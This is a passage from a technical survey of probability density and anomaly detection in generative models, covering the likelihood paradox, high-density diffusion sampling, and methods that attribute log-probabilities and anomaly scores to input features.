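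The paper's visual example is an image of 15,625 independently drawn pixels. Nearly all are one of many near-black shades, about one in 1,000 is white, and about one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. (The paper gives the share of white as 1001⁻³, but the densities it reports require 1/1001.) Viewers would notice the white pixels, while both detection methods flag only the dark grey ones. But the dark grey is ten times rarer than the white, so the example is less damaging to the methods than it looks. Each near-black shade is about as rare as white, so white is unusual only if the near-black shades are grouped as one colour, which is how people see them.

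### Objections to the invariance principle

The argument depends on step 1, which is arguably too strong because it covers every continuous invertible map, including maps designed to give wrong answers. A weaker principle might only require similar results for the representations people actually use. Le Lan and Dinh accept that hardly anyone designs inputs to mislead a detector. But they point out that ordinary images have already passed through steps that nobody chose with anomalies in mind, such as the colour tuning of film and sensors, or downsampling. Converting between stored values and light intensities is an ordinary change of this kind, and it can shift log-densities by thousands of nats.

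A more basic objection is that nothing is an anomaly in itself. An income can be far from all others in euros but close to them on a logarithmic scale, so perhaps a detector should give different answers on the two scales. This is reasonable, but anyone who holds this view must explain why one scale is right for the purpose. The density provides no reason to prefer one, so most of Le Lan and Dinh's conclusion holds even if one rejects their principle.

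The argument also assumes that the density is positive everywhere. A configuration with zero density has zero density in all coordinates, so a perfect model could flag it in any representation. The distributions of animal photographs and house-number pictures may well not overlap. Le Lan and Dinh answer that practical models spread some density over the whole space, and that adding any Gaussian noise to the data, however slight, would make the distributions overlap. This answer is weaker than the rest of the paper, because with very slight noise the density at a house-number picture would be positive but extremely small, and only a map that distorts space extremely could hide that.

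For discrete data such as text, relabelling the configurations does not change their probabilities, so the argument does not apply directly. Le Lan and Dinh note that someone still has to choose the units, for example by deciding how to split text into tokens, and that this choice affects the probabilities.

One way to make assumptions about anomalies explicit is to choose a background distribution q that describes where they might come from, then score each input x by the ratio p(x)/q(x), where p is the density of the data. A change of coordinates leaves this ratio the same because it divides both densities by the same Jacobian determinant. Scoring by density alone amounts to using a uniform q, so it assumes that anomalies are spread evenly over whatever coordinates the data have.

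Another way is to choose a representation for the purpose. In *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models*, Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues (2022) wanted to generate rare kinds of images. They found that a diffusion model's likelihood estimates did not agree with several common measures of density or with human judgement, so they fitted a Gaussian for each class to the internal activations of an image classifier and measured density there. Steering a diffusion model towards low density under this measure produced images with unusual objects and backgrounds, although strong steering also needed a second signal to keep the images realistic. A classifier discards much of its input, so this method does more than change coordinates. It also assumes that whatever the classifier discards is irrelevant to whether an image is unusual.

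### Models that rated house numbers above their own test images

The problem became widely known after Nalisnick and colleagues showed in 2019 that generative models trained on CIFAR-10 can give higher likelihood to SVHN images than to CIFAR-10 test images. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, while SVHN contains house numbers cropped from street photographs.

*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) reports that a normalizing flow used in this way has an AUROC below 10%. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. A value below 10% means the flow separates familiar from unfamiliar images well but ranks them in the wrong order.

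One of several proposed explanations comes from Nalisnick and colleagues, who used a quadratic approximation to the log-density around the average of the data. In this approximation, simple statistics such as the mean and variance of the pixels determine the result. For example, suppose the training data have 3,072 independent Gaussian features, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has pixel values, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose a second dataset is the same except that its standard deviation is 0.8. Even under a perfect model of the training data, the second dataset has an average log-density 553 nats higher than the training data, because its points lie closer to the centre.

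A second explanation refers to entropy. If data come from a distribution q, their average log-density under a model p is

E_q[log p(x)] = −H(q) − KL(q‖p)

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p) measures how far q is from p and is never negative. Unfamiliar data lose log-density through the mismatch but can gain more if they have low entropy. In the Gaussian example, the mismatch costs 133 nats and the lower entropy gains 686. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* builds on an analysis of this kind by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem.

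Complexity offers a similar explanation for single images. A simple image compresses into a short file, and a good density model should also give it a short code, and therefore a high probability. Serrà and colleagues proposed correcting for this with the anomaly score −log₂ p(x) − L(x), where L(x) is the number of bits a general-purpose compressor needs for the image. This is a ratio test that uses the compressor as the background distribution. Ren and colleagues instead trained a second generative model as the background.

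According to the typicality explanation, the model's densities may be correct, and the mistake is to treat high density as a sign that an input is typical. In the Gaussian example, the log-density of the training data has a standard deviation of 39 nats, so a test that compares log-densities would easily detect a difference of 553 nats. But the test fails if unfamiliar data have an average log-density close to that of the training data.

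These four explanations are largely compatible, because the data with the smaller standard deviation have different low-level statistics, lower entropy, shorter codes and an untypically high density. Researchers disagree, however, about whether the trained models also get the density wrong. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) lists the architecture of normalizing flows as one explanation, and Le Lan and Dinh mention researchers who assume that the two collections do not overlap and therefore blame estimation errors.

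Flows are not the only models that assign higher density to simple images. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* sorted the CIFAR-10 test images by density under many independently trained models of different kinds. The highest-density images tended to have smooth backgrounds, large uniform areas and few fine details. The comparison also includes models trained on only the lowest-density image. If such a model still assigns higher density to simple images, it is unlikely to have learned this from its training data.

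*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticizes existing corrections for reducing a model to one number or a few. It instead compares batches of inputs using the likelihood at each node of a probabilistic circuit, a model that combines simple distributions through sums and products. The problem may also depend on the type of data, as *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) treats it as uncommon in tables.

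### Searching for the images with the highest density

Ordinary sampling almost never produces the images with the highest probability density, just as flipping the coin almost never gives 100 heads. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) introduces a sampler that looks for these images.

To generate an image, a diffusion model lowers the noise level t from its maximum T to 0 in small steps. In one common method, each step follows the direction

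f(t)x − g²(t) ∇ log p_t(x)

backwards in time and then adds a little fresh noise. Here p_t is the density of images with noise at level t, and the noise schedule determines f and g. Karczewski and colleagues use this method down to a chosen threshold and then stop adding fresh noise. A standard deterministic method, the probability-flow equation, also adds none, but it halves the gradient term to compensate and so preserves the distribution. Karczewski and colleagues keep the full gradient term, which carries the image towards higher density.

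For example, suppose the data is a single standard Gaussian feature, and at the threshold the noise has variance 3 and the noisy value is 2. The ordinary sampler returns a random value with mean 0.5 and variance 0.75. Probability flow returns 1. The high-density sampler returns 0.5, the most probable clean value given the noisy one. Over many runs, the high-density sampler's outputs have a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with 1 for the data. With 1,000 such features, its outputs would lie near radius 15.8 instead of 31.6, and the log-density is about 375 nats higher at the smaller radius.

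This procedure finds the most probable clean image almost exactly for Gaussian data, but only approximately for real images. Karczewski and colleagues also derive an equation that follows the exact maximum when a smooth path to it exists. They estimate that each step would take at least 6,000 times as much computation as a gradient evaluation for CIFAR-10, and about 400,000 times as much for 256-by-256-pixel images.

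The approximation works well enough to find images with much higher density. On CIFAR-10, none of 512 ordinary samples from the same noisy image had a higher density than the new sampler's result at any noise level tested. The next table gives the average negative log-density, in bits per input feature, for three other models, using the best threshold tried for each. Lower values mean higher density, and they can be negative because a density can exceed 1.

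| Images | Ordinary sampler | High-density sampler |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 64 by 64 | 3.16 | −2.74 |
| Faces (FFHQ), 256 by 256 | 1.01 | −4.01 |
| Churches, 256 by 256 | 0.77 | −1.15 |

A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 input features, so the difference for faces adds up to almost a million bits.

These extremely dense images do not look like photographs. If the sampler stops adding noise while the image is still very noisy, it tends to produce a blank picture. Stopping at a moderate noise level gives something like a cartoon, even though the training collections contain no cartoons, and stopping at a low level gives a blurry image. Karczewski and colleagues saw similar results with Stable Diffusion, even when they prompted it for a photo. Stable Diffusion removes noise in a compressed representation instead of in pixels.

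The coin example may explain why a model can produce cartoons without having seen any. A moderately noisy photograph of a face probably still determines the outline and the main colours, but not the exact texture of skin and hair. The ordinary sampler fills in one of many possible textures, and each has a low density because there are so many. The densest image has almost no texture, just as the most probable sequence of flips has no tails. Karczewski and colleagues explain the result through local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways an image can vary slightly and remain plausible. This number is lower for cartoons and blurry images than for detailed photographs.

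They then tested which changes to existing photographs raise the density. Blurring test images from FFHQ always raised it, and stronger blurring raised it more. They also compressed 1,344 images, made from 192 photographs at each of seven levels of blur (including none), and found a 97% correlation between log-density and file size, their measure of the information in an image. Images with smaller files had higher density. Much of this correlation may come from the blur, which changes file size and density together, so it does not show that file size predicts density equally well among unaltered photographs. Karczewski and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that pasting a grey patch into an image raises its likelihood under a flow-based model.

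### How density varies among real photographs

Guth and colleagues studied the densities of real photographs directly. Dual score matching, the method behind their energy network, relies on two equations. Let y be a clean image x plus Gaussian noise of variance t in each of d features. The true energy U(y, t) then satisfies

∂U/∂y = E[(y − x)/t | y]

∂U/∂t = E[d/(2t) − ‖y − x‖²/(2t²) | y]

During training, x is known, so the quantities in the brackets are known, and the network learns to match its two derivatives to them. The first equation determines how energy differs between images at the same noise level, and the second determines how it changes with the noise level. In the example of two groups of samples separated by empty space, strong enough noise merges the groups, so the network can compare their energies through noisier images without relying on the empty region.

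The network took almost four times as long to train as an ordinary diffusion network, but it computed the log-densities of 50,000 images in 12 seconds. The usual integration would have taken more than three hours.

When Guth and colleagues trained two networks on separate small sets of images, the networks gave the same image very different log-densities. The networks nearly agreed once each was trained on 100,000 images, though the images with the highest density needed the most data. But both networks have the same architecture and could share the same error. Guth and colleagues acknowledge that the values could be biased, and this is a serious possibility because other models assign higher density to simple images.

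Guth and colleagues measure log-density in decibels per dimension, where an increase of 10 multiplies the density by a factor of 10 for every input feature. Their 50,000 grey test images, with 4,096 pixels each, spanned 34.4 decibels per dimension, so the densest image had about 10^14,000 times the density of the least dense. Low-density images still appear in the collection because there are vastly more possible images at low densities, which nearly makes up for the difference in density.

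Log probability density therefore varies much more across photographs than in the Gaussian example. Its standard deviation would be about 0.05 decibels per dimension for a Gaussian with 4,096 independent features, while the curve that Guth and colleagues fitted to ImageNet implies about 4. This makes the typicality test less useful for single images. A narrow accepted range excludes many ordinary photographs, but a range wide enough to include them also includes many unfamiliar images. Averaging over a batch of independent images narrows the range, but the test then applies only to the batch as a whole.

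The images with the highest probability density have low contrast and are sparse, meaning that a few strong edges or patches account for most of the variation in the image. A constant grey image ranked above all of the example photographs. Overall brightness had little effect on density, but this result applies to stored pixel values and might not hold for light intensities. Blending two images of medium or high density usually lowered the density sharply, because two superimposed photographs do not look like a natural one. Blending two heavily textured images raised it slightly, probably because the blend had less contrast.

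Guth and colleagues also measured how many dimensions the plausible images around a photograph x fill. They add noise of variance t to x, remove it with the best possible denoiser, and divide the average squared error by t. Suppose an image has two pixels and the plausible images near x form a line. The denoiser can remove noise at right angles to the line, because it leads away from plausible images, but not noise along the line, which leads to other plausible images. The remaining error is t, and dividing it by t gives a dimension of 1. For real photographs at many noise levels, the values covered almost the whole range from 0 to 4,096. Images with high density had few dimensions, and densely textured ones had many. Similarly, for a network trained on colour images from CIFAR-10, the outliers with unusually high density were grey photographs, which can vary in only a third as many ways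 because their three colour channels are equal.

*Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* extends dual score matching to noise that is stronger in some pixels or spatial frequencies than in others. Because very strong noise hides the part of the image it covers, one network can estimate both the density of the visible part and the density of a complete image given that part.

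Guth and colleagues use volume to explain the SVHN result as well. Imagine a collection with two kinds of image, each spread evenly over its own region of the space. If kind i has frequency f_i and its region has width r_i in each of d dimensions, its energy is approximately

U_i = d log r_i − log f_i

Suppose d = 4,096, the first kind makes up 99% of the collection, and its region is 10% wider in each dimension than the second kind's. The first kind's higher frequency raises its log-density by 4.6 nats relative to the second, but its greater width lowers it by 390 nats. The rare kind therefore has a much higher density, and the same could be true of a kind of image absent from the collection. Guth and colleagues warn that training does not control the energy far from the data, so their model may be unreliable for detecting unfamiliar images.

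The same calculation limits what we can learn from log p(x) about how common a kind of photograph is. Guth and colleagues compared networks trained on separate images and estimated an error of about 0.1 decibels per dimension. Photographs typically differ by 10 decibels per dimension, so the error hardly affects their ranking. But over 4,096 pixels it amounts to a factor of 10⁴¹ in density, so we can't tell from log p(x) whether one kind of photograph is twice as common as another.

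## Dividing a log-probability or anomaly score among input features

When input features are independent, the log-probability of a configuration is a sum with one term per feature. Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon (2018), in *Towards Explaining Anomalies*, write out this sum for an uncorrelated Gaussian, where each feature lowers the log-probability by its squared distance from the mean, divided by twice its variance. But the features of photographs, sentences and proteins depend on each other, and the log-probability under a model that captures this dependence does not separate into one term per feature.

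### Two ordinary values, one improbable pair

Suppose x_1 and x_2 are Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The energy is then half the squared Mahalanobis distance, a distance from the mean that takes the correlation into account:

D² = (x_1² − 1.8 x_1x_2 + x_2²) / 0.19

D² is 4.2 at (2, 2) and 80 at (2, −2), so the density is about 3 × 10¹⁶ times lower at the second point. Both coordinates of each point are two standard deviations from their means, so checking one feature at a time would not distinguish the points. The difference in D² comes entirely from the term that contains x_1x_2.

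The chain rule of probability offers one way to divide the 80:

log p(x_1, x_2) = log p(x_1) + log p(x_2 | x_1)

By itself, x_1 = 2 has a squared distance of 4. Given x_1 = 2, we expect x_2 to be 1.8 with a variance of 0.19, so x_2 = −2 adds (−2 − 1.8)²/0.19 = 76. If we start with x_2 instead, x_2 gets 4 and x_1 gets 76, so whichever feature comes second gets almost all of the score.

Shapley values average the two orders. If v(S) is the squared distance of the features in S, ignoring the others, each feature has a value of (4 + 76)/2 = 40. Equal shares seem reasonable for two features in symmetrical positions. At (2, 0), where D² is 21.1, the methods disagree:

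| Method | x_1 | x_2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chain rule, x_1 first | 4 | 17.1 |
| Chain rule, x_2 first | 21.1 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 12.5 | 8.5 |
| Integrated gradients from the mean | 21.1 | 0 |

All four divisions satisfy completeness, but they differ on whether x_2 = 0 is unusual. That value is exactly average for x_2 but far from the 1.8 expected after seeing x_1 = 2. The distribution does not determine which comparison to make, so we have to choose one. At (2, −2), the combination of values is improbable. If the two features are readings from sensors that normally agree, the model can be used to detect that they disagree, but an engineer needs other evidence to find out which sensor is broken.

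### Surprising tokens and the tokens that explain them

An autoregressive model applies the chain rule in a fixed order:

log p(x) = log p(x_1) + log p(x_2 | x_1) + log p(x_3 | x_1, x_2) + …

A language model already computes the log-probability of each token given the tokens before it, so dividing a text's log-probability among its tokens takes no extra computation. Suppose a model is given "She poured the milk into the" and assigns "glass" a probability of 0.2 and "piano" a probability of 0.00001. The surprisal, or negative log-probability, is then 1.6 nats for "glass" and 11.5 nats for "piano". In "Into the piano she poured the milk", much of the surprisal would probably fall on "poured" or "milk" instead, because "piano" has already appeared. Per-token log-probabilities therefore show where a sequence becomes surprising when read from left to right, but the mistake, if there is one, may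 be earlier.

The per-token values also don't show which earlier tokens made a token probable. The 1.6 nats for "glass" could be low because of "poured", "milk" or both. To find out, we have to explain the conditional probability of "glass". Next-token prediction is classification with one class per token in the vocabulary, so methods for classifiers apply. *Inseq* (2023) collects many of these methods in a software library for models that generate sequences, and can display the attributions with the probability of each generated token.

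Researchers have not settled on a best method. In 2025 comparisons by Arras and colleagues and by You and colleagues, AttnLRP did better than the version of LRP with constant attention weights on some models and tests but not on others.

For longer outputs, *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) defines token attribution as scoring each source in the input X by its influence on the generated sequence Y. A source might be a single token or a whole sentence of a document. The quantity to explain is log p(Y | X), and an obvious way to measure a source's influence is to remove it.

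As in classifiers, removing features one at a time can understate the importance of features that carry the same information. Suppose a prompt contains the sentences "Anna moved to Lisbon" and "Anna works in Lisbon", and then asks where she lives. The probability of "Lisbon" might be 0.9 with both sentences, 0.8 without the first, 0.85 without the second and 0.01 without either. Removing only the first sentence lowers the log-probability by 0.12, and removing only the second lowers it by 0.06, but removing both lowers it by 4.5. The sentences' Shapley values, 2.28 and 2.22, add up to 4.5 but don't show that either sentence alone is nearly enough.

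Answers with several tokens pose another difficulty. If the model writes "Lisbon" as "Lis" and "bon", the second piece is almost certain once the first is there, whatever the prompt contains. An explanation of "bon" alone would credit "Lis" and make the prompt look unimportant. Explaining log p(Y | X) for the whole answer avoids this, because it includes the log-probability of "Lis", which depends on the prompt.

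Some evaluations compare attributions with people's labels. For image editing, *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) scores how much each word of a prompt influenced the result and calculates the probability that a relevant word scores higher than an irrelevant one. This rewards an explanation for highlighting the words that should matter, so a correct explanation would lose points if the model responded to an irrelevant word.

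### Rewriting an anomaly detector as a network

Neuralization rewrites a model without layers as a neural network with exactly the same output, without retraining. Relevance propagation can then divide that output among the input features.

Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon did this for the one-class support vector machine, an anomaly detector that keeps some of its training examples u_j and gives each a weight α_j. With a Gaussian kernel, it places a bump around each example and adds the bumps up. A kernel density estimator has the same form, except that it keeps every training example and weights them equally. The negative logarithm of the sum is an anomaly score o(x), and two layers can compute it:

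h_j = ‖x − u_j‖² / (2σ²) − log α_j

o(x) = −log Σ_j exp(−h_j)

The first layer measures the distance to each training example. The second takes a soft minimum, which is close to the smallest h_j and somewhat lower when several are nearly as small. An input therefore gets a high score only if it is far from all the training examples.

To explain the score, we go backwards through the two layers. Each training example receives the share

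R_j = o(x) · exp(−h_j) / Σ_k exp(−h_k)

so the nearest examples receive the most. Each R_j then goes to the input features in proportion to their squared differences from u_j.

If the three training examples are at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 4), σ = 1, and all weights are 1, then the input (2, 1) has a score of −log(0.082 + 0.082 + 0.011) = 1.74.

| Training example | Squared distance | h_j | Share of score | R_j | To x_1 | To x_2 |
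|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 5 | 2.5 | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| (4, 0) | 5 | 2.5 | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| (2, 4) | 9 | 4.5 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Total | | | 1 | 1.74 | 1.30 | 0.44 |

The input differs from (0, 0) by 2 in x_1 and by 1 in x_2, so x_1 receives four fifths of that example's 0.82. In total, x_1 accounts for 1.30 of the score and x_2 for 0.44. With other weights, the rule can leave undistributed a part of R_j that does not depend on distance, so the attributions may sum to less than the score.

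The derivative of the score with respect to x_1 is zero at this input. A small increase in x_1 brings the input closer to (4, 0) but farther from (0, 0), and the two effects cancel. Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon give this as a reason not to use sensitivity for anomalies that lie between groups of training data. This input is anomalous mainly because x_1 places it in such a gap, but sensitivity would attribute none of the score to x_1.

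### Explaining why an input is normal

The same rewriting does not work for explaining why an input is normal. An input is normal if it resembles at least one training example, so Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon describe normality with a maximum over similarities instead of a minimum over distances. They divide it among the training examples but not among the input features. In a model with a single training example u, the most normal input is u itself, and the density falls off equally in all directions from it, so no feature stands out as the reason. For this kind of model, the best answer to "What makes this input probable?" may be a list of similar examples.

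They also require that, far from the data, an anomaly score grow with ordinary distance at the same rate in every direction. The negative log-probability of the correlated Gaussian fails this condition, because (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the mean but have very different scores. In their view, a covariance learned from the data overrides the natural distance between inputs. Treating ordinary distance as natural is plausible for pixels, which share a unit, but less so for a table with one column in euros and another in years, where the distance depends on the units. A kernel density estimator can still represent a correlation through the positions of its training examples.

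One of their experiments used pairs of images. In the training data, the left image was always the same handwritten digit and the right one was blank. When a test pair had a wrong digit on the left and another digit on the right, the rewritten support vector machine assigned relevance to both sides. A Gaussian without correlations largely ignored the wrong digit on the left, because the pixels on the right never varied in training and dividing by their variance makes any ink there look extremely anomalous. The experiment compares two models as well as two explanations, though, and the Gaussian's explanation may correctly describe the Gaussian.

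A common check for classifiers is to delete the highest-rated pixels and see how fast the output falls. This check does not carry over to anomaly detection, because deleting a pixel can make a picture look stranger. Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon instead removed features from the distance calculation, one at a time. Once all features are removed, every distance is zero and the input counts as normal. They used the model's training examples as the standard of normality, so the check needs no realistic replacement for the missing pixels.

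### Why this cluster rather than another?

Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, extended neuralization to k-means, which assigns each input to the cluster with the nearest centre. They call the combination of rewriting and relevance propagation NEON. For an input in cluster c with centre μ_c, the network first compares each competing centre μ_k with μ_c:

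h_k = ‖x − μ_k‖² − ‖x − μ_c‖² = 2(μ_c − μ_k) · x + ‖μ_k‖² − ‖μ_c‖²

The squares of x cancel, so this layer is linear. The next layer takes a soft minimum over the competing clusters, since the input belongs to c only if c fits it better than every other cluster does. Multiplying the result by a constant that controls how sharp the assignments are gives the logit for membership in c.

Suppose the centres are (1, 0) and (5, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Then h = −8x_1 + 24 = 16, and x_2 has a weight of zero. The input is 3 units away from both centres in x_2, which could make it an anomaly, but x_2 does not affect which cluster it belongs to. An explanation of the anomaly score would therefore highlight x_2, while an explanation of the cluster would highlight x_1.

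Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues also cover versions of k-means that use kernels or the activations of a deep network. For kernels, the network they recommend compares pairs of training examples, so its first layer grows with the square of the number of examples per cluster. *Identifying Dominant Industrial Sectors in Market States of the S&P 500* (2022) applies the method to clusters of stock market data. It builds one network per cluster, because each network tests only one cluster against all the others.

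### Integrated gradients for generative sequence models

Biologists often have examples of proteins that work but few reliable examples of proteins that do not. A classifier needs both, and the choice of negative examples can change what it learns. Frank, Widrich and colleagues therefore train a generative model on positive examples alone and examine which sequence positions it has learned to rely on. They describe this method, Generative Attribution Metric Analysis (GAMA), in *Attribution assignment for deep-generative sequence models enables interpretability analysis using positive-only data* (2026; first version posted June 2025).

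The generative model is an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one element at a time and predicts the next. The method has four steps:

1. Save a copy of the LSTM with its random starting weights, then train the original on the sequences.
2. For each sequence, compute integrated gradients from every input position to every output of the trained model, with a baseline of zeros.
3. Do the same for the untrained copy.
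4. Compare the two sets of values at each position t, and rank the positions by the result.

The comparison uses the formula

M(t) = |median_trained(t) − median_untrained(t)| · V(t) / Σ_i V(i)

where V(t) is the variance of the trained model's values at position t plus that of the untrained model's. The untrained copy removes patterns that come from the architecture or the starting weights. Frank and colleagues liken M to standard statistics that divide a difference by its spread, but the formula multiplies by the spread, so positions with more variable attributions score higher. They chose it after noticing that important positions had both a large shift and a high variance.

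The paper describes averaging the integrated gradients over the 21 possible outputs, which are 20 amino acids and a stop signal. The probabilities of these outputs always sum to one, so their derivatives cancel and the average should be zero. The actual calculation probably differs from this description, for example by using logits or absolute values. If it uses logits, the average measures a shift common to all of them, which has no effect on the probabilities.

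Frank and colleagues tested GAMA on 270 artificial datasets of random 16-amino-acid sequences. They planted a motif of two to four amino acids at known positions, for example L at position 2 and Y at position 4, and mixed in varying amounts of sequences without the motif. AND logic required every amino acid of the motif, OR logic required at least one, and XOR logic used the "exclusive or". For a motif with k positions, they counted how many were missing from GAMA's top k.

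With AND, GAMA missed none when at least 80% of the sequences contained the motif, and fewer than half when the share was 40% to 70%. With OR, it missed fewer than half when the share was 50% or more. XOR was hardest, but the paper is inconsistent about the result. When the share was 90% or more, the miss rate was below 50% according to the text and above 50% according to a figure caption. Integrated gradients also largely failed to recover XOR motifs from classifiers with access to negative examples, so the difficulty is not specific to generative models.

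Integrated gradients from the trained model alone rarely found the motifs, which supports comparing it with an untrained copy. The comparison with guessing is less reliable. Frank and colleagues report that random choices miss 93% of the positions, but choosing two, three or four positions out of 16 should miss 88%, 81% or 75% on average. The tests show that GAMA can recover a motif from a trained network, but the datasets make AND motifs easy to find without one. Every amino acid is equally common outside the motif, so counting amino acids at each position would be enough.

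### From planted motifs to antibodies

The next test used simulated antibodies, for which a program called Absolut! calculated how strongly each amino acid in the binding loop contributes to binding a target. Frank and colleagues trained an LSTM on strong binders for each of four targets and compared GAMA's scores with these contributions. The rank correlation was 0.74 for one target and statistically significant for two of the four. They had searched the simulated data for the binding sites with the most regular sequences, so GAMA may do worse on a typical target.

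A further test of GAMA used laboratory data on 8,955 variants of trastuzumab, an antibody that binds to the protein HER2. The variants differ in one loop of the antibody, and all still bind HER2. In the crystal structure of the original antibody, positions 102 to 105 touch HER2. GAMA's four highest-rated positions were 103, 104, 105 and 107, so three matched. It is unclear whether 107 is a mistake, because the variants may bind slightly differently, and an amino acid can matter by shaping the loop without touching HER2.

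GAMA averages over all the sequences because integrated gradients for a single sequence were too noisy to interpret. It therefore describes which positions matter across a dataset, but cannot explain why the model assigns a high probability to one antibody. It also scores one position at a time. Antibodies whose binding depends on combinations of positions would need scores for pairs and larger groups, which Frank and colleagues list as future work.

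Good results on one protein may not carry over to others. *Residue-Level Attributions in Protein Language Models Do Not Recover Allergen Epitopes* (2026) tested several methods, including integrated gradients, gradient times input and occlusion, on models that use labelled data. The attributions did not recover the parts of allergens that antibodies recognize.

### Explaining a representation without a label

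Many unsupervised models produce neither a probability nor an anomaly score. An encoder, for example, turns an input into a vector of activations, called a representation, for other programs to use. Someone using a classifier can choose the logit for "horse" as the output to explain, but the entries of a representation have no names, so none is an obvious choice.

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, solve this by constructing a single output. Let f(x) be the representation of the input we want to explain. For any other input z, define

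g_x(z) = f(x) · f(z)

The function g_x(z) is the inner product of the representations f(x) and f(z), with f(x) held fixed while z varies. Label-free feature importance applies an ordinary attribution method to g_x at z = x. The method must satisfy linearity, as integrated gradients and Shapley values do.

For example, let f(x) = (x_1 + x_2, 3x_2) and x = (2, 1). The representation is (3, 3), so g_x(z) = 3(z_1 + z_2) + 3 · 3z_2 = 3z_1 + 12z_2. Relative to a baseline of zeros, x_1 contributes 6 and x_2 contributes 12. Their sum, 18, is the squared length of the representation. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove the general form of this completeness property, in which the attributions sum to the squared length of f(x) minus a constant that depends on the baseline.

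The inner product weights units by their activation, so inactive units do not count. Rotating the representation does not change the result, which makes sense if the axes have no meaning. But multiplying one unit by 10 would increase its influence a hundredfold, even if the next program divides it by 10. The squared length is also not a log-probability. Label-free importance shows which features shape the representation, and a feature can do that whether it makes the input common or rare.

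Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the method on three encoders, for handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and small colour photographs. Replacing the highest-rated features changed the representation much more than replacing random ones, and integrated gradients worked best for all three. They also compared digit encoders trained separately to reconstruct images, remove noise and fill in missing parts. Attributions from different encoders had correlations of 0.31 to 0.39, so the training task affects which pixels matter. Their correlations with a classifier's attributions were similar, at 0.32 to 0.44.

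Adding up all the units may hide what each one does. Crabbé and van der Schaar examined single units in variational autoencoders designed so that each unit would follow one property of the image, such as the position or size of a shape. The units' attribution maps were still hard to interpret. Strengthening the pressure to separate the properties made the maps slightly less similar to each other for digits but more similar for simple shapes. They point out that position and size are both visible at the edges of a shape, so two units can track different properties while using the same pixels.

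### Deviations and increments

An anomaly can also be a mismatch between a prediction and an observation. Suppose a model f predicts a car's fuel consumption from its speed and load, and one trip uses far more fuel than predicted. *Generative Perturbation Analysis for Probabilistic Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (Idé and Abe, 2023) distinguishes two quantities that one could explain. The deviation is the gap between the observed value y and the prediction f(x). The increment is the gap between f(x) and the prediction at a reference input.

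LIME, integrated gradients and Shapley values provably ignore the deviation f(x) − y, even if we apply them to it instead of to f(x). The observed y is a constant, so it does not affect the derivatives with respect to x that integrated gradients uses. In LIME, it only changes the intercept of the linear model. In Shapley values, v(S ∪ {i}) and v(S) both contain −y, which cancels when we subtract them. All three methods would therefore give a normal trip and an anomalous one the same explanation if the speed and load were the same.

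Their example is f(x_1, x_2) = 2 cos(πx_1) cos(πx_2) at the input (1/2, 0), where the prediction is 0. An observation of y = 0 is normal, while y = 1 and y = −1 are anomalies in opposite directions.

| Method | y = 1 | y = 0 | y = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | (−6.28, 0) | (−6.28, 0) | (−6.28, 0) |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | (−2, 0) | (−2, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 1) | (−0.67, 2.67) | (−0.67, 2.67) | (−0.67, 2.67) |
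| Shapley values | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Correction to the input | (−0.17, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.17, 0) |

The last row instead shows how the input would have to change for the observation to look normal. If x_1 were 1/3 instead of 1/2, the prediction would be 1. *Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation* (2022) introduced this kind of explanation, and *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (2023) developed it further. Both methods search near the input for a correction δ that makes up for the likelihood lost through the anomaly. Idé and Abe add a distribution for each entry of δ to show how certain the correction is, assuming that small corrections are more likely than large ones. Their method needs only the model's outputs, not its training data.

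In data on diabetes patients, Idé and Abe examined the patient whose disease progression deviated most from a network's prediction. Their method gave body mass index a correction of −0.81, since the observed progression was low for someone with such a high index. LIME, integrated gradients and Shapley values gave the index positive scores. Those scores correctly describe the prediction, which rises with the index and was above average for this patient, but they don't explain why the observed progression was lower. Idé and Abe consider such corrections useful for deciding what to change, but the correction alone is not enough for that, because the patient's result may be due to a measurement error or to something the model does not include.

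The distributions can also make a correction look too certain. Idé and Abe first find the best correction overall, then vary one entry at a time with the others fixed. If f = x_1 + x_2 and the observation is 1 too high, the best correction is close to (0.5, 0.5). Changing only one entry makes the fit worse, so both distributions can be narrow, even though (1, 0) and (0, 1) would explain the observation just as well.

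Their proof concerns predictions of a separate quantity y, so it does not apply to a density model, where the unusual values are themselves the input and affect the derivatives of log p(x). One can still look for changes that make an improbable configuration more probable. In the correlated Gaussian, changing (2, −2) to either (2, 1.8) or (−1.8, −2) lowers the squared distance from 80 to 4. Each changes one feature by 3.8, so even a search for the smallest change to a single feature ends in a tie.

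## Interactions, hidden units and latent factors in generative models

When two values are improbable only in combination, how we divide the score between them depends on the rule we choose. We can avoid that choice by treating the combination as the feature. For binary data, the energy function can include a term for each such combination. Models with hidden units represent many of these combinations with fewer learned features. Researchers can compare these features with the data, or change them and see what the model generates.

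### Single, pairwise and higher terms

Let each input feature v_i be 0 or 1. If no configuration has zero probability, then

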